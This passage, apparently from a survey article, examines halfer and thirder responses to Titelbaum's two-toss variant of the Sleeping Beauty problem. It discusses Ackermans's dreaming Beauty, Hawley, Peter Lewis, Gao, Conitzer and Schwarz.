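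Ackermans also denies that there is a stalemate. Whether evidence is admissible depends on the claim in question and its chance, and the two arguments apply direct inference to different claims. Their conflict therefore shows only that at least one of them is wrong. Ackermans thinks the argument from the experiment is at fault. It assigns a credence of 1/2 to there being a single waking-day toss that lands heads, which happens exactly when the Monday coin lands heads. The argument therefore starts from the halfer's answer to the original problem, which thirders reject.

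The Monday coin is fair, and Ackermans accepts that thirders must explain why its fairness does not settle their credence that it lands heads. He argues that Beauty learns something about the coin from being awake. The experimenters wake her today only if the Monday coin lands tails or today is Monday, so she knows "tails or Monday", which is evidence against heads.

He supports this with a theorem from Wallmann and Hawthorne's *Admissibility Troubles for Bayesian Direct Inference Principles* (2018). If someone's credence in A matches its chance, and she then learns "A or F" without already being certain of it, her credence in A must rise. Conditionalizing divides her prior credence in A by her prior credence in "A or F", which is less than 1.

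There are two reasons to be cautious about the theorem. First, Wallmann and Hawthorne present such results as a problem for theories of direct inference, on which several kinds of "intuitively innocent statements" are inadmissible. Second, the theorem applies only if Beauty starts out uncertain of "tails or Monday", but she is certain of it whenever she is awake in the experiment.

Pust made a similar point against Horgan. In *Sleeping beauty, evidential support and indexical knowledge* (2013), he treats an epistemic probability as a degree of belief someone could rationally have in some possible situation. On this view, the probability of "I am awake now" is always 1, so Beauty cannot update on it. Horgan had replied in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2008) that evidence can support a claim to some degree even if nobody could be in a situation where the claim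 is true. Ackermans avoids this dispute by describing a situation in which Beauty is conscious but not awake.

### Beauty dreams

Ackermans (2024) gives the fullest version of the story in *Sleeping Beauty*. Beauty has a lucid dream on both Monday morning and Tuesday morning, before the experimenters wake her or leave her asleep. She knows that she is dreaming and reasons perfectly well, but she cannot tell which day it is. So the experimenters must erase her memories of Monday however the coin lands. Otherwise, if it landed heads, she would remember Monday in her Tuesday dream. Published versions of the problem differ on this, and Ackermans notes that none of the authors who had her memories erased only after tails remarked on the difference.

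Beauty has the dream whether the coin lands heads or tails, so it gives her no evidence about the coin, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2. The two mornings feel the same, so her credence that it is Monday is also 1/2. She knows the rule that links the day, the coin and her waking, but Ackermans argues that this rule is irrelevant until she wakes. Suppose you do not know whether it is Monday, and a friend tosses a coin out of sight. She says that in a minute she will raise her hand if and only if the coin landed tails or it is Monday. Until the minute is up, her announcement should not change your credence about the coin or the day.

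While dreaming, Beauty therefore gives 1/4 to each combination of day and Monday coin result. When the experimenters wake her, she can rule out the combination of Tuesday and heads. Conditionalizing leaves three equally likely cases, so her credence in heads on the Monday coin is 1/3.

Ackermans does not use the dream to calculate a credence for today's coin, but that calculation is easy to add. The last column gives the credences that Meacham's rule would produce instead.

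| Beauty's situation | Dreaming | Awake, by conditionalization | Awake, by Meacham's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, Monday coin lands heads | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Monday, Monday coin lands tails | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Tuesday, Monday coin lands heads | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday, Monday coin lands tails | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Credence in heads on the Monday coin | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Credence in heads on today's coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/8 |

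If Beauty conditionalizes, waking lowers her credence that the Monday coin lands heads but does not change her credence that today's coin lands heads. She rules out a Tuesday case, in which today's coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, so removing it favours neither outcome. This helps Ackermans, who in his reply to Pust defends a credence of 1/2 in heads for today's coin mainly by appealing to Titelbaum's picture of Beauty with the coin in her hand.

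Meacham's rule reverses the pattern. Beauty's credence that the Monday coin lands heads stays the same, but her credence that today's coin lands heads rises from 1/2 to 5/8. Ackermans finds this combination embarrassing. Double-halfers have to say that Beauty's evidence is admissible for the Monday coin but inadmissible for today's coin, which conflicts with the motive Titelbaum attributes to them.

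### Lewisian halfers and the dream

Lewisian halfers have fewer ways to respond, because they have Beauty conditionalize when she learns that it is Monday and so have little excuse for not having her do the same when she wakes. Ackermans's 2026 paper uses the dream to argue against them. The four cases need not be equally likely. As long as the dreamer gives some credence to its being Tuesday and the Monday coin landing heads, waking must lower her credence in heads below 1/2.

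Halfers could answer that the original Beauty does not dream. Ackermans replies that remembering a dream is no evidence about the coin, since the dreaming Beauty would have dreamt whether it landed heads or tails. If credences should depend only on relevant evidence, a Beauty who never dreams should also have a credence of 1/3 in heads.

A Lewisian could instead let credences depend on expected accuracy, as Schwarz does. Ackermans objects that Schwarz's rule gives different answers in versions of the problem that differ only in what Beauty remembers on Wednesday, which should not matter. Her credence in heads is 1/2 if the experimenters erase Monday's memories only after tails, 1/3 if they erase them however the coin lands, and 3/7 if they erase Tuesday's memories as well.

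Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over moments that Beauty cannot tell apart. The repaired rule gives 1/2 in all three versions if she does not dream, and he considers it the best defence Lewisian halfers have. But if she also cares about how accurate she will be after learning that it is Monday, the result on one common measure of accuracy is about 0.42 instead of the halfer's 1/2.

### Can Beauty conditionalize on being awake?

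Ackermans says that the dream does not refute double-halfers, who can refuse to conditionalize. A 2012 argument by Pust would support them. As Ackermans reconstructs it, the thought "the experimenters wake me today" is a different thought at each moment. While dreaming at eleven o'clock, Beauty could not have had the thought she has after waking, at one. She therefore had no earlier credence conditional on it, so she cannot conditionalize on it. If so, "tails or Monday" can never change anyone's credence from 1/2, and it is hard to see how it could be inadmissible.

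Ackermans has two replies. The first is that nobody needs to move from one credence to the other. The question is which credence each body of evidence supports, and the two credences could even belong to Beauty in different possible worlds, one where she dreams and one where she does not. This reply depends on the claim that evidence supports definite credences regardless of how anyone reaches them, which Pust's earlier argument against Horgan partly challenges. The second reply is that the dreamer's credence in heads on the supposition of "tails or Monday" is already below 1/2, which may be enough to make the evidence relevant.

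The other reply is that people can conditionalize on self-locating evidence as long as its truth does not change in the meantime. That excludes the clock at 6:01, but the truth of "today is Monday" doesn't change between noon and 12:05. Ackermans gives the example of someone who doesn't know what day it is and whose grocery store closes only on Mondays. Her credence that the store is open today is 6/7. If she learns that it is Monday or Tuesday, her credence should fall to 1/2, and a theory of belief that forbids this is mistaken.

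The example is a good answer to the claim that such updating is impossible, but it does not show that Meacham's rule is wrong, because the rule gives the same result. The shopper wonders about the store only once, so the day she does so is a fact about the world, and her new information excludes some possible worlds.

The same is true of an example that Ackermans uses against rules like Meacham's. You do not know which day of June it is, and someone tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, you will die within seconds, unless today is June 1. You survive. Conditionalization makes you about 97 percent confident of tails, and Ackermans thinks a halfer rule would absurdly leave you at 1/2. But the coin is tossed only once, so your survival rules out every world in which it was tossed after June 1 and landed heads. Meacham's rule therefore also gives about 97 percent. Beauty's case is different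 because she dreams on both days in every run, so waking lets her rule out a day within the heads world but not the heads world itself.

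## Can a halfer reject one of the argument's premises?

One of Titelbaum's four premises is the halfer's own view of the Monday coin, and another comes from the rules of the experiment. So a halfer who wants a credence of 1/2 for today's coin has to take an unusual view of Tuesday or of how credences add up.

### Being certain that it is Monday

If Beauty gives Tuesday a credence of 0, the problem disappears. She is then certain that today's coin is the Monday coin, and her credence that it lands heads is exactly 1/2. Hawley (2010), in *Inertia, Optimism and Beauty*, argues that she should be certain that it is Monday whenever she wakes during the experiment. Hawley wrote before Titelbaum and does not discuss a second toss, but the result for today's coin follows from this view.

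The argument starts from two claims that double-halfers like. Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, and so should her credence in heads given that it is Monday. By the same arithmetic Lewis used to get 2/3, both can be 1/2 only if she is certain that it is Monday. Other double-halfers avoid this conclusion by giving up ordinary conditionalization, but Hawley keeps it and accepts that Beauty should be certain it is Monday.

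Hawley calls this policy optimistic. Beauty is always right on Monday, and she is wrong only on Tuesday, after the Monday coin has landed tails. She cannot be certain of the correct day each time, because the experimenters reset her beliefs on Monday night. Hawley answers the objection that Beauty has no evidence for Monday over Tuesday by arguing that nobody can tell waking life from a sufficiently vivid dream either, yet we are rightly certain that we are awake.

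Hawley argues that this Beauty can avoid a pair of bets that would guarantee her a loss. Suppose that on Sunday she pays $15 for a ticket that pays $30 if the coin lands tails, and that at each awakening she can pay $30 for a ticket that pays $40 if it is Monday. If she always buys, she loses $5 however the coin lands. Hawley replies that she would refuse the second ticket. She is sure that it would win her $10 today, but she also expects that after tails she would buy it again tomorrow and lose $30. Her expected result from buying it is 1/2 × $10 + 1/2 × (−$20), a loss of $5. Refusing saves her money, but her position is still strange, because she foresees that tomorrow she may be wrong about its being Monday while just as certain of it as she is now.

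Schwarz, who calls the view "steadfast halfing", agrees that it would be correct if only Beauty's next awakening mattered. On Sunday she knows that she will next wake on Monday, so being certain then that it is Monday will make her beliefs as accurate as possible. But if the coin lands tails, she will have the same beliefs again on Tuesday, and Schwarz thinks their accuracy on both days should count.

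Suppose Beauty knows in advance that the coin landed tails. If she is certain each time she wakes that it is Monday, she is exactly right once and completely wrong once, so her total error, measured by squared distance from the truth, is 1. If she instead gives Monday and Tuesday probability 1/2 each, she is moderately wrong twice, and her total error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2.

Hawley could answer that the experimenters tamper with Beauty's beliefs only after tails, so after heads she can still be certain. Schwarz replies that what is rational for her cannot depend on how an unseen coin landed. If it could, after heads she should also be certain that the coin landed heads. He compares her to someone who knows that a coin toss decided whether a wall is painted red or only lit to look red. That person cannot be confident that the wall is red, even if it is. The same point weakens Hawley's comparison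 with dreaming, because Beauty knows the chance of a misleading Tuesday awakening, while nobody knows a comparable chance of a perfectly lifelike dream.

### Giving equivalent claims different credences

Peter Lewis (not David Lewis, after whom Lewisian halfers are named) would block the derivation one step earlier. In *Credence and self-location* (2009), he argues that Beauty should have credence 1/2 that the coin lands heads, but credence 1/3 that it lands heads and it is Monday. He attributes the whole dispute to the assumption that a claim about the world is a special kind of self-locating claim.

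The derivation moves from the halfer's credence of 1/2 in "the Monday coin lands heads" to a credence of 1/2 in "it is Monday and the Monday coin lands heads". Peter Lewis instead has Beauty give 1/3 to the longer claim. If she also gives 1/3 to each of her two tails awakenings, her credence that today's coin lands heads is 1/2, with 1/3 coming from Monday and 1/6 from Tuesday. She then keeps the halfer's credence about the Monday coin but uses the thirder's credences for claims that refer to today.

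Keeping 1/2 this way is hard to accept because it makes Beauty more confident of heads than of something that heads guarantees, which the ordinary axioms of probability forbid. When she is awake, she knows that if the Monday coin lands heads, it is Monday. The gap of 1/6 would have to be her credence that the coin lands heads and it is not Monday, which she knows is impossible. Gao (2018), in *Perspective Reasoning and the Solution to the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, finds the gap "very hard to swallow" for the same reason. Gao adds that Peter Lewis reaches the 1/3 through betting arguments that pool Beauty's winnings from both awakenings. A halfer can reply, as Arntzenius does, that fair odds on a repeated bet need not match a credence.

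### Refusing to give the day a credence

Gao's own solution is to deny that "today is Monday" has a probability at all. The same idea appears in dadadarren's *Perspective Reasoning and the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post mentions Titelbaum's paper in only one line of a list of eight consequences, where dadadarren claims that this kind of double-halfing avoids the embarrassment.

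Gao and dadadarren distinguish two ways of thinking about the experiment. From Beauty's point of view, "today" needs no explanation, because it is the day she is living through. To an outside observer, Monday and Tuesday are two days, neither of which is "today". To ask how probable it is that today is Monday, one must pick out today from Beauty's point of view and then treat it, from the observer's, as one of two interchangeable days. They hold that no single perspective allows both, so the question has no answer.

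Titelbaum's sum gives Beauty's credence in heads today as h + t/2, where t is her credence that it is Tuesday. This would make the sum impossible to calculate, because t would not exist. She also couldn't conditionalize on its being Monday, so the pressure towards Lewis's 2/3 would disappear.

Gao still gives today's coin a credence of 1/2, and thinks this is obvious, because the question makes sense from Beauty's point of view and the coin is fair and not yet tossed. A random process determines how today's coin lands, but no random process determines which day is today. But dadadarren allows that the day could have a probability in a different experiment. If a coin toss determined whether Beauty slept through Monday and woke only on Tuesday, she could ask how probable it was that today was Monday, because she would be asking how the coin landed.

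Even on these terms, it is hard to keep a credence of 1/2 in heads for both today's coin and the Monday coin. Gao also gives 1/2 to "this is a heads awakening". In the two-toss case, if this is a heads awakening, today's coin is the Monday coin and it lands heads. If both claims have a credence of 1/2, no credence is left for the other way today's coin can land heads, which is on a Tuesday after tails. Gao would presumably say that this possibility has no probability, rather than a probability of 0. But in standard probability theory, if two claims have probabilities and one implies the other, the case where only the weaker one is true also has a probability. Gao's view therefore needs a different theory of probability, which Gao doesn't provide.

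Gao's method of counting causes more trouble. Gao measures frequencies from Beauty's own point of view by having her repeat the experiment within ever shorter periods, so that each new run fits in before the next memory erasure. She can then remember all the runs, and the coin that decides whether there is a second awakening lands heads in about half of them.

Gao does not apply this method to the two-toss case, but we can. In the half of Beauty's runs where the deciding coin lands heads, today's coin always lands heads. In the other half, today's coin can land heads only if she is at a second awakening, and then it does so half the time. If she is at a second awakening in a share q of those tails runs, today's coin lands heads in 1/2 + q/4 of all her runs. That is more than 1/2 unless q is 0, and it is 5/8 if q is 1/2. Gao could say that q has no definite value, but then the frequency of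 heads for today's coin would have no definite value either, and the count would give no reason to prefer 1/2.

### The calendar outside the room

Commenters under dadadarren's post argued about the day itself and did not discuss Titelbaum's case. One asked dadadarren to imagine a calendar outside the room and a Beauty who has to predict what she will see on it. The same commenter calculated the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if it is Monday. Over two runs, one with heads and one with tails, the experimenter would sell three tickets and pay out on two, so the fair price is $2/3.

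dadadarren replied that "today is Tuesday" is a perfectly meaningful statement and that a calendar can confirm it. He objects only to giving it a probability in this experiment, where "this awakening" is not the result of any random selection. He also thinks that bets prove little, since halfers and thirders disagree about how to set them up. The commenter came back with the point that the day is part of the external world, as open to checking as a coin toss.

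The commenter's position seems stronger. People have credences about many things that no random process settled, such as whether some distant digit of pi is even. Pust, too, doubts that "today is Monday" has an objective chance, but people can have a credence in a claim that has no objective chance. A Beauty who is about to look at the calendar knows which two days it might show, yet dadadarren's reply gives her no way to form an expectation about which one she will see.

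A later LessWrong post, *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty*, rejects the usual list of possibilities for another reason. It argues that "tails and Monday" and "tails and Tuesday" are not exclusive outcomes, because after tails both awakenings happen to the same person. The objection does not apply to a version in which the experimenters create one person after heads and two after tails, where the post accepts that someone who finds herself in Room 1 should be 2/3 confident of heads. Gao, by contrast, treats copying a person the same way as erasing her memory.

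The post does not mention Titelbaum. It defends 1/2 with a simulation that counts each run once instead of each awakening. This works for the Monday coin because the correct answer is the same at both awakenings. But counting by run cannot determine what Beauty should believe about today's coin, because in a quarter of all runs the Monday coin lands tails and the Tuesday coin lands heads, so the correct answer changes from one day to the next.

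### A case that does not ask about today

Refusing to assign credences about the day also does not help a double-halfer who follows the Halfer Rule in Conitzer's example. There, Beauty wakes on both days, sees that day's coin, and is asked whether the two coins landed the same way. That question is about the world and does not mention today.

There are four possible worlds, each with a chance of 1/4. Suppose Beauty sees heads. The last two columns show the thirder's credences, which follow from counting the awakenings at which she sees heads, and the credences given by an alternative halfer rule that Conitzer considers.

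| Monday coin, Tuesday coin | Days on which she sees heads | Halfer Rule | Thirder | Alternative halfer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | both | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| heads, tails | Monday | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| tails, heads | Tuesday | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| tails, tails | neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coins match only in the first and last rows, so the Halfer Rule gives a match a credence of 1/3. But the coins are fair and independent, so that credence should surely be 1/2. Unlike Titelbaum's result, this one does not depend on how the halfer divides her credence between the days.

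Gao rejects the Halfer Rule and does not discuss Conitzer's example, but the ban on mixing perspectives gives no clear answer there. From Beauty's own point of view, today's coin landed heads and the other coin is a separate fair toss, so her credence in a match should be 1/2. An outside observer can use only the fact that she sees heads on at least one day, which gives 1/3. Both perspectives give 1/2 in the original problem, which Gao counts in the view's favour. Here they differ, and the ban does not specify which one Beauty should use.

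Conitzer then asks whether halfers could adopt a better rule. He changes the example so that the experimenters wake Beauty only on days when that day's coin lands heads. Here he thinks any halfer must give 1/3 to each of the three remaining worlds, because the only reason to favour two heads is that it contains two awakenings, and that is how thirders reason. But what happens on tails days seems like it should not affect what she believes on a heads day. If it does not, her answer in the original example is again 1/3.

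A halfer can avoid the argument's conclusion only by letting Beauty's credence depend on whether she would also have been awake in circumstances she can tell apart from her present ones. Conitzer's alternative rule does this by having her treat her current experience as a random pick from all her waking experiences in the actual world. In the original example, the pick is certain to be a heads experience if both coins landed heads, but has only a 1/2 chance of being one if just one coin did. Her credence in two heads is therefore 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8), or 1/2. In the changed example, all her waking experiences are heads experiences in each of the three worlds, so her credence is 1/3.

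A drawback of the rule is that two people who share all their information can rationally disagree, as John Pittard had found in a related case. In Gao's simple version, an alien tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, puts a copy of you in a second room. A friend who picks one of the two rooms at random finds you there. Your friend's credence in heads falls to 1/3, because a randomly chosen room was more likely to be occupied after tails. Yours stays at 1/2, because the friend was equally likely to pick your room whether the coin landed heads or tails. Pittard and Gao accept the disagreement, but Conitzer points out that a bookmaker could profit from it by betting with both people.

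The rule also conflicts with the double-halfer's view of the original Sleeping Beauty problem. Suppose Beauty learns that it is Monday. A random pick from her awakenings is certain to be a Monday awakening if the coin landed heads, but has only a 1/2 chance of being one if it landed tails. Her credence in heads therefore rises to 2/3, which is Lewis's answer, whereas double-halfers say it should stay at 1/2.

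### Accepting a credence above 1/2

A halfer could decide that Lewis was right. She would then accept a credence of 5/8 that today's coin lands heads, rising to 2/3 once she learns that it is Monday, and would have no reason to look for a faulty premise. Schwarz's argument from accuracy leads to Lewis's view, although he does not discuss the two-toss case.

In Schwarz's argument, Beauty chooses on Sunday the credences she expects to be most accurate when she wakes. Her one heads awakening gets a weight of 1/2, and her two tails awakenings get 1/4 each. On any suitable measure of accuracy, the best credences equal these weights. When she learns that it is Monday, the same weights lead to Lewis's credence of 2/3 in heads. A double-halfer therefore cannot use this argument to defend 1/2 on waking and then stay at 1/2 after Beauty learns that it is Monday.

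As in Builes's comparison, adding up accuracy over all the awakenings would favour 1/3. Schwarz argues against adding with the story of Fred, who will be teleported to one moon in his sleep and, if a coin lands tails, also to a second. Adding would make Fred 2/3 confident of tails when he wakes. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, people constantly split into copies. Adding would also make anyone who is unsure whether this happens grow more and more confident that it does, without any relevant evidence, which Schwarz thinks is plainly wrong.

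Raising her credence in heads to 2/3 can cost Beauty money. In a version of an argument by Kai Draper and Pust that Hawley recounts, she pays $15 on Sunday for a ticket that pays $30 if the coin lands tails. On Monday afternoon, when she knows it is Monday, she pays $20 for a ticket that pays $30 if the coin lands heads. Exactly one ticket pays, so she spends $35 and gets back $30. Schwarz grants that a Lewisian halfer can be exploited through bets, but says this is to be expected of someone whose memory may be erased.

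He also constructs a sure loss for thirders. On Sunday a thirder accepts a deal in which she wins $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails. When she wakes, she is offered a second deal, in which she loses $9 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The second deal is settled only once, and after tails it takes effect only if she agrees to it on both days. If she is confident enough that she would agree both times, she accepts and loses $1 however the coin lands.

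Schwarz also concedes to thirders that Beauty's evidence on waking, taken by itself, supports heads only to degree 1/3. He still thinks her credence should be 1/2, because rational beliefs must also fit properly with the beliefs she held before. By the thirder's calculation, her evidence supports heads on today's coin to degree 1/3 + 1/6, or 1/2, while Schwarz's rule gives her a credence of 5/8. On his view, Beauty could therefore agree with Titelbaum that she has no evidence favouring heads on today's coin and still be more confident of heads than of tails.
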